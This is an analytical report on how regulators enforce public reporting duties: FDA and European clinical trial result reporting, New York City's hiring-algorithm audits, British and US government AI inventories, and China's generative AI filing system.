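George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, wrote in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies report trial results better than universities do. He was summarising a study that covered more trials than the act does. He attributes the difference to staffing. Big drug companies have regulatory departments whose job is to meet reporting deadlines, while at an academic medical centre the task may fall to the doctor who ran the trial.

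The 2021 figures don't contradict this, because they can't show whether industry or universities comply more. Ramachandran and colleagues reported that 43.2% of 3,951 industry trials complied fully with the act, as did 17 (42.5%) of the 40 universities with the most covered trials. The first figure is a share of trials and the second a share of institutions, so a university that reported 99 trials and missed one would not count as fully compliant.

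Staffing probably explains only part of the companies' lead. A sponsor that asks the FDA to approve a product must certify that it has met its registry duties, and the act makes knowingly filing a false certificate an offence. Companies expect to return to the FDA with other products. Most academic researchers never apply for approval, so they never have to certify this.

Lawyers who advise sponsors attribute most reporting failures to disorganisation. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) lists missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over who is responsible, and sponsors that no longer exist. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* adds slow data cleaning and hospitals that send data to the sponsor late. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two other lawyers say that researchers often think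 about the journal article and forget the separate duty to report to the registry.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in April 2026 that companies "far too often" suppress unfavourable results. A commissioner announcing a crackdown has an interest in blaming concealment, just as sponsors' lawyers have an interest in an innocent explanation. The pattern by type of sponsor somewhat supports the lawyers' explanation. If concealment were the main cause, we would expect the worst record among large companies, whose share prices can fall after a failed trial, rather than among universities. Concealment could still explain many individual cases, and a missing result may be unfavourable even when nobody meant to hide it.

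The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, runs its own trials and pays universities to run many more. Tidmarsh notes that reporting improved after the 2017 rule, particularly for NIH-funded studies. The NIH introduced a reporting policy for its grantees at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the rule alone.

The NIH policy goes further than the act. If a researcher owes results only because a grant requires them, the FDA has no power to act, as it pointed out in its 2024 letter. Only the NIH can, by withholding money. Most researchers would fear that penalty far more than a letter from the FDA, but Ramachandran and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the NIH had historically declined to take any such action on its own. The NIH was also the agency best placed to spot late grantees, because it keeps a list of trials with apparent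 problems and is the parent body of the library that runs the registry.

### The enforcement ladder

When a report is missing, the FDA first sends a Preliminary Notice of Noncompliance, or Pre-Notice, in which it names the trial and warns that it will check again after 30 days. If it then concludes that the party broke the law, the act requires it to issue a Notice of Noncompliance, which it posts online and which gives the party another 30 days to comply. Daily fines can begin only after that period. The act also allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding, and the FDA raises both this limit and the daily one with inflation. A sponsor that ignored a Notice for a year after the second 30 days could owe more than $3.6 million.

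| Step | Number issued | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder message | Over 2,200, all on 30 March 2026 | No figures published |
| Pre-Notice | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 | Over 90% of early recipients reported |
| Notice of Noncompliance | 8 from 2021 to July 2026, probably 10 by November | 6 of the first 8 cases closed by July 2026 |
| Fine | None by July 2026 | – |

The Pre-Notice and Notice totals come from Wicks and Clissold and from the table on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties. In that table, an FDA response letter appears to mark a closed case.

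One recent case went through most of these steps. On 17 March 2026 the FDA signed a Pre-Notice to Duchesnay, a Canadian company, about a trial of its morning-sickness drug Diclegis in pregnant adolescents. The company had entered results in the registry's system by June 2022 but had never finished submitting them, so the public couldn't see them. Duchesnay still hadn't finished by October, seven months after the Pre-Notice, when the FDA sent noncompliance letters to it and another company, Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). Both letters were probably formal Notices, which would bring the total to ten.

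The FDA's reluctance to impose fines is a choice. Its 2020 guidance stated that it "generally intends to seek" penalties from a party that does nothing within 30 days of a Notice, according to the professional society RAPS. In 2023 Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, represented by Christopher Morten, a co-author of the 2021 paper, petitioned the FDA to use fines and to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year. The FDA refused both requests. It said that a fine requires gathering evidence, choosing witnesses and going through a hearing before an administrative judge, with two further levels of appeal, and that it aimed to get results posted without legal action. It also said that staff must check each case by hand before sending a letter and have other compliance work to do.

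The FDA did agree to publish its Pre-Notices, and in December 2023 it posted all those it had sent. Until then, only the recipients saw them unless someone obtained copies under freedom-of-information law. The FDA has also sent more of them, going from 58 between 2013 and April 2021 (about seven a year) to 174 in the following five years (about 35 a year). The total of 232 over thirteen years is still smaller than the number the petition asked for in a single year.

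### What a letter achieves

Sponsors usually respond to a Pre-Notice. Ramachandran and colleagues obtained all 58 early letters, 57 of which concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90% of those 57 recipients had reported, taking a median of about three weeks. The first three recipients of a Notice, none of whom had acted on a Pre-Notice, posted their results within a month. Califf gave a similar rate in December 2023, when the FDA had sent over 100 Pre-Notices, but his figure covers parties that "successfully" addressed the problem, which could include sponsors who showed that they were not required to report.

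There was no comparison group, so some recipients might have reported anyway. But few sponsors that had already missed the deadline would have reported within three weeks by coincidence, so the letters very probably caused most of the reports. The short delay also suggests that many sponsors already had the results and could have reported them earlier, but were unwilling or had other priorities.

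It's less clear that the same would happen if the FDA wrote to everyone. Its staff confirm that a trial appears to be covered before they send a letter, so ambiguous cases drop out. They also give priority to products that pose higher risks or meet a serious public health need, and to parties with a history of violations, according to Rachelle Swann's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, a set of slides from the FDA's drug centre. Repeat offenders might be harder to persuade than the average sponsor, which would make 90% an underestimate. But cases are easier when the duty is clear and the sponsor still exists. When the FDA could not resolve a case, for example because the company was defunct, it closed the file without any results.

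A little over half of the first 58 Pre-Notices went to industry and none went to a federal agency, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Disclosure*, although the NIH was responsible for many of the trials with missing results. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how one government body would react to a letter from another.

In 32 cases obtained from the FDA, Curtin and colleagues found a strong correlation between how soon the agency sent a Pre-Notice and how soon the sponsor complied. If they counted both delays from the trial's deadline, some correlation was inevitable, because sponsors that wait for a letter before reporting will report later if the letter comes later. They also found that sponsors responded faster to Notices than to Pre-Notices. This is plausible because Notices are public and can lead to fines, but only a handful of the 32 cases involved Notices.

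The FDA has cited its inspections as evidence of good compliance. By October 2023 it had conducted more than 430 inspections of sponsors and researchers since the rule took effect and found few violations of the registry requirements. Yet an estimated quarter or more of covered trials have no results. This is most likely because inspectors mostly visit sponsors whose products the FDA is reviewing, and those sponsors have the strongest incentive to keep their records in order. Fewer than 5% of Pre-Notices had come from inspections or complaints, and the FDA found the rest by searching its data.

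None of this shows that the letters changed the behaviour of anyone who didn't receive one. In 2021 there was about one Pre-Notice for every 50 trials with missing results, and the letters were private. A sponsor that waited had little chance of hearing from the FDA, and if it did, it could post the results and pay nothing. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, the factory reports its spill because silence risks a larger fine, but under the FDA's practice a sponsor that waits for the letter pays the same as one that reports on time.

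Most sponsors still report their results, though often late. Fear of a fine can't be the main reason, since no sponsor has ever been fined. Professional norms, the certificate that accompanies an application and the wish to stay on good terms with a regulator probably all contribute. The record of follow-up studies on approved drugs is consistent with this. The FDA orders these studies, or companies promise them, when it approves a drug, and it knows which ones to expect. A study that RAPS described in July 2026 found that companies had completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published the vast majority of the results, in the registry or elsewhere.

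### The messages of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA contacted more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or had not cleared the library's quality check. That was about 13 times as many trials as all its Pre-Notices had covered since 2013. The messages were a milder enforcement step than a Pre-Notice. They asked for voluntary compliance, and the FDA described them as an extra step before it considered regulatory action.

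A reminder takes the FDA far less work than a Pre-Notice if staff don't first check each trial by hand, and the number sent suggests that they didn't. Some recipients may therefore have owed nothing or had a valid reason for delay, so a response rate well below 90% would not prove that a reminder works less well than a Pre-Notice.

The FDA does not appear to have published how many recipients then reported. Assuming the 3,000 trials made up the whole 29.6%, the share of covered trials without results would fall to about 3% if nine in ten reported, as the early recipients of Pre-Notices did, and to about 21% if three in ten did. In the first case, the FDA could have closed most of the gap years ago with an email campaign. In the second, it would need steps it has rarely or never used.

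The campaign's effect will be hard to measure even if the figures appear, because the FDA seems to have written to everyone at once, which left no comparable group of late sponsors without a message. Had it written to a random half first, the difference between the halves three months later would have shown the effect of a reminder. Any surge of late reports in April and May 2026 should still be visible in the Oxford tracker, which updates weekly, but the tracker can't separate trials whose sponsors received a message from those whose sponsors did not.

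## Reporting trial results in Europe and the United Kingdom

The FDA can fine sponsors that don't report trial results but has chosen not to. For most of the past decade, European regulators generally had no power to impose fines. Sponsors faced publicity instead. From 2018 a website named and ranked them, and in Britain a parliamentary committee wrote to universities with missing results.

### Half of the results were missing

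Since 2004, sponsors of drug trials in the EU have had to enter each trial in the EU Clinical Trials Register, run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Under a 2012 European Commission guideline, they must also post results there within 12 months of the trial's end, or within six months for some trials in children. The guideline also covers trials that had already finished, and after software delays, sponsors had until 21 December 2016 to post those results. Most phase 1 trials are exempt, but there are few other exceptions, so outsiders can work out which sponsors must post results more easily than under the American law.

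Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, checked in January 2018 whether sponsors had posted results that were due. From all 31,821 trials on the register, they kept those that had finished in every country, then removed any that were exempt, had ended too recently or had no end date. This left 7,274 trials with results clearly due, and sponsors had posted results for 3,601 of them (49.5%). Commercial sponsors had reported 68.1% of their trials, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11.0%. The rate was 77.9% for the quarter of trials run by the most active sponsors and 18.4% for the quarter run by the least active.

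Results missing from the register may still be public. The team searched for 100 of them and found 46 in journals and 5 elsewhere.

### How errors in the register hid overdue trials

The register has a separate entry for each country where a trial runs, with its own status and end date. Of the 11,531 trials that had finished in every country, 3,392 (29.4%) gave no end date, so the register did not show whether their results were due. Most probably were, since about nine in ten of the trials with an end date were past the deadline. Only 22% of the eligible undated trials had results. If nine in ten of them were due, including them would lower the overall reporting rate from 49.5% to about 42%.

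Another 5,754 trials had finished in some countries but not others, according to their entries, yet 4,846 of them gave an end date for the whole trial, which should appear only once every country has finished. Sponsors had posted results for 63% of the 5,754, so leaving these trials out probably made compliance look worse than it was. The two errors may roughly cancel out, and "about half" is still a fair estimate. But a regulator could not have used the register to draw up a full list of sponsors to chase.

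Trials that remain "ongoing" in the register for years after they end are harder to detect, because their results are never counted as due. *European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting* (Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues, 2022) covers the five non-commercial sponsors with the most due trials in each of ten countries. In the UK, 495 of these sponsors' 764 registered trials (65%) had results due by May 2021, compared with 78 of 586 (13%) in France and 91 of 923 (10%) in the Netherlands. Some of this gap may reflect newer or longer trials, but its size suggests that many French and Dutch trials had ended without anyone updating their entries. In Italy, almost half of the sponsors' trials had missing or contradictory dates or statuses, against 3% in the UK.

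TranspariMED, a campaign group, separately estimated that results were missing for 1,221 older single-country trials in Italy, 884 in Spain and 839 in the Netherlands, and called these figures conservative. TranspariMED (2021) asked national regulators to update the completion status of every trial.

### Rankings and a letter from Parliament

Goldacre and colleagues launched a website, the EU Trials Tracker, with their paper and designed it to update every month. It lists each sponsor's overdue trials and ranks sponsors by the share they have reported. In the first ranking, drug companies held most of the top places and universities held most of the bottom ones.

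The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into missing trial results the same year. In January 2019 its chair wrote to more than 50 universities and other public bodies, asking them to upload their missing drug-trial results by the summer. The committee would then hold a public hearing and invite persistent offenders to explain themselves, but it did not threaten a fine.

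*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers et al., 2022) followed 20 major universities, whose average reporting rate rose from 29% in October 2018 to 91% in June 2021. Imperial College London went from reporting 5 of 19 due trials to 93 of 97, and King's College London from 6 of 12 to 69 of 69.

The 29% average understates reporting in 2018 because it gives a university with one due trial the same weight as one with 61. Adding up the trials in Keestra and colleagues' table shows that universities had reported results for 119 of 232 due trials (51%) in 2018 and 737 of 796 (93%) in 2021. The number of due trials more than tripled, probably because universities were correcting the status of trials that had ended long before while trying to clear the backlog.

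The committee's letters covered only drug trials on the EU register. In October 2020, only 10.2% of the UK universities' trials on ClinicalTrials.gov had summary results on that site. The universities had done what the committee asked and little more, which supports the view that political pressure caused the improvement. However, regulations also required results only for drug trials, so the legal duty may have mattered as well. Written policies changed less than behaviour did. In 2020, six of the 20 universities still had no policy requiring researchers to post drug-trial results on the EU register.

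### Regulators that chased sponsors

Outside the UK, much depended on national regulators. According to a joint report published by Health Action International (2022), an Amsterdam-based campaign group, regulators in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands were prompting sponsors to post old results, while those in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden appeared to be doing little or nothing.

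The EMA gave national regulators lists of overdue trials. According to RAPS, Belgium's regulator said sponsors had uploaded results for 45% of the 577 trials on its list after it contacted them. In Denmark, sponsors published about 230 of some 300 missing results after the regulator stepped up its talks with them.

The table uses Dal-Ré and colleagues' figures for 47 of the 49 large non-commercial sponsors they tracked over time. It leaves out one Norwegian sponsor and one international group.

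| Country | Reported, January 2018 | Reported, May 2021 | Regulator prompting sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 105 of 250 (42%) | 768 of 814 (94%) | Yes |
| Belgium | 1 of 30 (3%) | 90 of 130 (69%) | Yes |
| Germany | 1 of 151 (1%) | 133 of 230 (58%) | Yes |
| Austria | 13 of 234 (6%) | 125 of 312 (40%) | Yes |
| Denmark | 17 of 201 (8%) | 142 of 359 (40%) | Yes |
| Finland | 0 of 12 | 4 of 18 (22%) | Yes |
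| Netherlands | 0 of 21 | 20 of 95 (21%) | Yes |
| Sweden | 0 of 33 | 18 of 49 (37%) | Little or none |
| Italy | 0 of 18 | 2 of 20 (10%) | Little or none |
| France | 0 of 14 | 1 of 57 (2%) | Little or none |
| Spain | 0 of 4 | 0 of 15 | Little or none |

The last column describes 2022, except for the UK, where an older TranspariMED post says that the regulator engaged with sponsors.

Outside the UK, sponsors in the countries with active regulators had reported 45% of due trials by May 2021, compared with 15% in the other four countries. This comparison exaggerates the regulators' effect, because some of the prompting came after May 2021, and a country whose regulator prompts sponsors may also have universities that take reporting more seriously. Swedish sponsors, with little or no prompting, did nearly as well as Danish ones.

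### Publicity, regulators, funders and staff

The EU Trials Tracker can't be the main reason for the British improvement, because it ranked French and Spanish universities just as publicly and they reported almost no results. British universities also faced a parliamentary committee that had set a deadline and planned a hearing, and domestic campaigners who used the tracker's figures. Dal-Ré and colleagues likewise credit campaigning and political interest. They suggest that a late-2019 advocacy report, which put German universities' reporting rate at 7%, may have helped in Germany.

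Reporting also rose outside the UK, so not all of the British gain is due to Parliament. Among the 49 sponsors, the share of due trials without results fell from 58% to 6% in the UK and from 94% to 57% elsewhere. British universities were already reporting a larger share of their results at the start, possibly because their regulator was already in contact with them. Parliament's letters probably explain much of the difference between the two declines, but nobody can measure their share precisely because the letters targeted only one country and several other things happened at the same time.

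Funders probably had little to do with it. According to its *Review of clinical trials*, the UK's Medical Research Council has been able to suspend funding since February 2020 for failure to register a trial, but not for failure to report results. The council also acknowledged that it did not audit compliance between 2019 and 2023 (Medical Research Council, 2025). French researchers may now have a stronger incentive, since a French ministry has cut funding to those who fail to register and report trials, according to a 2026 TranspariMED headline.

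Staffing matters, but outside pressure may be what makes institutions invest in it. The ten largest commercial sponsors, which can afford dedicated staff, had reported 98.8% of their due trials by May 2021. Imperial left its written policy unchanged but told Keestra's team that it now ran workshops for researchers and sent them reminders. Reporting rates also varied widely among universities under the same regulator. In Belgium, KU Leuven reported 98% of its due trials, while Ghent University reported 21%. The Technical University of Munich's rate rose by 90 percentage points, but Ludwig-Maximilians University, in the same city, had reported only 5 of 40 trials. National pressure can't explain these gaps, which most likely depended on whether someone inside the university took charge of the backlog.

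### The new European system

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in 2022, made reporting a legal duty for trials in a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). Sponsors must post a scientific summary and a version for lay readers within 12 months of the trial's end, or six months for trials in children, unless they have an extension. National regulators enforce the duty, and by 2022 those in seven large countries could fine sponsors up to €250,000, according to *New report flags gaps in clinical trial regulations across Europe* by Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED. These powers apply only to trials launched after January 2022.

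No regulator appears to have used them. In May 2026 Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, was still asking when the first fine would come. He had led the first study of compliance with the new rules, which examined the first 234 trials with results due, as of November 2025. Health Action International (2026) gave a breakdown in a letter to the EMA from 20 health groups:

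| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Full results, on time | 116 |
| Full results, late | 20 |
| Scientific results but no lay summary | 4 |
| Scientific document lacking key data | 47 |
| No scientific document | 47 |

The reporting rate was therefore 80% if any scientific document counts, 58% if the results must be complete, and 50% if they must also be on time. The 2018 study counted any results in the register, however late, so the 80% is the closest equivalent to its 49.5%. However, the old register used a structured form, while CTIS accepted PDFs that nobody checked. Some of the "results" documents said that researchers had not yet analysed the data, and others left it unclear whether any patients had taken part.

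These 234 trials may not be typical of the more than 8,400 in the registry that must eventually report results. Most of those were still running or had only recently ended.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) replied to the letter within weeks. In its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), dated 2 July, it announced email reminders to sponsors, better tools for national regulators to track late results, and a plan to publish reporting figures. One national regulator had told TranspariMED that it couldn't identify its overdue trials. Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026) reports that by November, the share of due trials with missing results was below 10% on the EMA's new quarterly indicator.

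The comparable share in the study was 20%, so reminders and publicity may have halved the share in a year. The EMA's indicator doesn't appear to test whether the documents contain the required data, and a quarter of those in the study did not. If that is still true, only about two-thirds of due trials have usable results. An outside dashboard built in Poland shows a different rate, possibly because its developers can't see which sponsors have extensions. The reminders also don't seem to lead to further action, such as a formal warning letter.

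### The UK's legal duty

The UK has been unable to add new trials to the EU register since leaving the EU, so the tracker that embarrassed its universities can't cover their newer trials. The available figures for newer trials are much worse. *Publishing and sharing results with participants report 2023*, from the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in England, covers all kinds of UK clinical trials that ended in 2023. Sponsors said they had published results on a public registry for 32% of these trials and had not done so for 44%. They sent no final report for the remaining 24%, even after staff reminders raised the response rate from 68% to 76%.

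The 32% isn't directly comparable with the universities' 91%, because it includes trials of devices and other treatments, which the committee's letters never covered, and relies on what sponsors said. It still suggests that the habit of reporting drug-trial results has not spread to the rest of British research.

Until this year, failing to register a trial or report its results was not in itself a criminal offence in the UK, according to Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026). Since 28 April 2026, sponsors of drug trials have had a legal duty to register before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first. They must also publish a summary of results in the same registry within 12 months of the trial's end worldwide (Collett, *Clinical trials regulations*, 2026) and offer participants a summary they can understand. The Health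 Research Authority plans to list sponsors who have not published results, or have not said whether they did, starting with its 2027 report. Results from a trial that ended on the day the law took effect are not due until late April 2027, so there is no record yet of how well sponsors comply with the reporting requirement.

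## Public registers of algorithms and AI systems

Governments began collecting reports on ordinary automated systems before most of the duties on frontier developers took effect. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software. Britain and the United States tell their own agencies to list the algorithms they use, and China makes companies file chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. Outsiders have more trouble working out who owes a report under the New York, British and American rules than they do for drug trials, because they can't see whether an employer or agency uses an algorithm that the rules cover.

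### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city keeps no central collection of the audits, so a reader has to look for them on each employer's website.

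The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured compliance with the law a few months after it took effect. They sampled 391 employers, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a job seeker might. After checking what the students found and writing to employers, the team counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

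Nobody knows how many of the 267 owed an audit, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. The 14 audits would amount to 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 used a covered tool, and 7% if 200 did.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore buy the same product and only one will owe an audit, depending on how their recruiters use it. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

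Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for a missing audit. The employer may have no such tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and withheld it, sent its notices to candidates privately, or posted the documents where nobody could find them. Only some of these are violations, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies, a problem the team called "null compliance". A researcher can therefore count the employers that comply but can't show that a particular employer doesn't.

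Of the 26 employers that replied to the team, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is a lawful way to avoid an audit. Another employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer saying its tool was not covered, so even the count of 18 may include audits the law did not require.

Employers who decide for themselves whether they are covered can make that decision after seeing their audit results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers had a reason to withhold a poor ratio, since it could help someone suing them for discrimination, and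 such a suit could cost far more than the city's fines. The auditors gave impressions, not measurements, but the pattern resembles drug companies' past habit of selectively publishing the trials that went well.

A longer search found more audits but did not settle which employers were missing. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software probably falls outside the law, so the true shortfall is smaller than these two figures suggest. They also noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved a copy could no longer see the earlier results.

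### What the State Comptroller found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

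The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The choice of companies matters more than the missed errors. All 32 came from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers that had already published audits. Complying therefore exposed an employer to some scrutiny that it could almost entirely avoid by posting nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a review of published audits could not have produced such evidence.

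The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look into why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, because the department cited limited resources when it defended its approach.

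Those resources have since grown. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described a department with a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. In principle, the department could ask silent employers how much weight they give a tool's scores, which outside researchers cannot make them disclose.

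### Britain's register of government algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published in November 2021, is a template that public bodies use to describe an algorithmic tool, why they use it and how it affects decisions. The government publishes the records on its website. Few bodies took part while it was voluntary. By March 2024 the government had published seven records, and eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they were "always or usually compliant", according to Computer Weekly. At least one of the eight probably had no record of its own, though it may have had nothing to report.

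The government had announced the previous month that central departments would have to use the standard. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encouraged other public bodies to use it.

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |

The January 2025 figure comes from a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, as cited in LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems 'hampering public sector adoption of AI'*. The May figure comes from Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and the latest figure from *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an undated outside collection, has 136 records from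 73 bodies.

Departments added 26 records in the ten months after March 2024 and 92 in the next fifteen. Between those two periods, the committee criticised departments for reporting too little and asked for an update on their compliance within six months, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. The government also committed to publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every covered tool that departments had identified by March 2025. Departments evidently published more when the duty was combined with a list of tools, a deadline and questions from a parliamentary committee than under the duty alone, much as British universities reported their trials once Parliament had written to them.

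The government met its commitment. Departments reached an apparent reporting rate of 100%, but this was measured against a list they had drawn up themselves, which left out the public bodies attached to them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), minister Ian Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. The number of tools missing from the register is therefore unknown.

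Murray also explained how the government enforces the standard, which is a policy and not a law. Before a team receives money for a covered tool, it must commit to publishing a record. The team has a reason to agree because it wants the money, and the check uses officials who already review spending requests. But the team can publish the record after it gets the money, so the record could still be late. A tool that needs no new budget would not go through the check.

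### American agency inventories

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Congress later wrote a reporting requirement into law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared the early inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the official instructions and told 15 of them to add required information.

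The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects the inventories and has since tightened its instructions. Listing every use of AI in commercial software would be impractical because so many office products now contain it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report these uses together, but agencies must still include them and certify every year that they exist. The Defense Department is exempt from this reporting.

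The 2025 inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of them had reached the pilot stage or full use. It puts the increase in total uses over 2024 at 105%, based on a 2024 total of 1,757. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, which would make the increase 69%. The higher 2024 total probably includes late filings.

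Neither percentage measures how fast agencies adopted AI, because agencies also changed what they reported. A spokesperson for one agency told FedScoop that its new list was longer partly because it included previously unreported research uses. The Energy Department's list grew in 2023 after officials clarified what counted as research, shrank the next year and then grew sharply in 2025. Basic and applied research is generally exempt unless it aims to produce a tool for the agency's own use, and officials can reasonably disagree about which research is exempt. The agency inventories thus have a milder version of New York's scope problem. Other omissions are deliberate. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department listed 315 entries for 2025 and noted that it had withheld some information because of legal restrictions on sharing it.

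New York City's government has had the same trouble with its own software. A follow-up by the State Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and relied on the agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city pointed out that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That doesn't contradict the audit, because the list can grow every year while the city still doesn't know which tools are missing.

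### China's filing system

In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" must assess its security and file it with the authorities. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which the provider files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the service with the regulator's provincial office. An application that merely calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a local registration, so the national regulator does not have to examine every product built on the same model.

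The Chinese regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the filing process, and providers must also publicly disclose details, according to MLex (2025). Filing works as a licence because providers need it to offer the service lawfully. The FDA can only pursue a sponsor after a trial ends, but a Chinese provider that hasn't completed the filing risks losing the product.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered locally |
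|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The first two filing totals come from Cui (2025) in *China Daily*, and the June 2025 row from MLex. The end-of-2025 figures, which imply the 105 registrations a year earlier, are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) gives the February totals. The last row adds the 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

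The growth partly reflects the industry's expansion, so it can't show what share of covered services had filed at any date. The totals are cumulative and count only successful filings, so they don't show how many services have since closed or how many applications were pending. They also don't measure accuracy, which depends on how closely officials examine each filing. Because the duty applies to public services, a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to file it, however capable the model is.

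### What a company does when unsure

Chinese companies could also argue about scope, since "public opinion attributes" is no more precise than New York's test of how much weight a score carries. But unclear definitions probably lead to missing reports in New York and unnecessary ones in China, because the companies face different risks. A New York employer that publishes an audit it didn't owe pays the auditor and may give evidence to people who want to sue it, while staying silent has had almost no consequences. A Chinese provider that files unnecessarily loses some time, but one that wrongly fails to file could lose access to its market.

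Conditional access also changes officials' work. New York's department has to find employers who have given no sign that they are covered. Chinese regulators and British budget officials can wait for applicants, but they have to process every application. China, which divides the work between central and provincial offices, had 446 filings in 2025 alone, while New York's department reviewed 32 audits. An understaffed licensing office would delay lawful products, whereas an understaffed complaints office mostly lets violations pass.

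Withholding access can pressure registrants to comply only if they still need something. Medical journals could withhold publication and British budget officials can withhold money, but an employer that already owns its hiring software needs nothing from the city.

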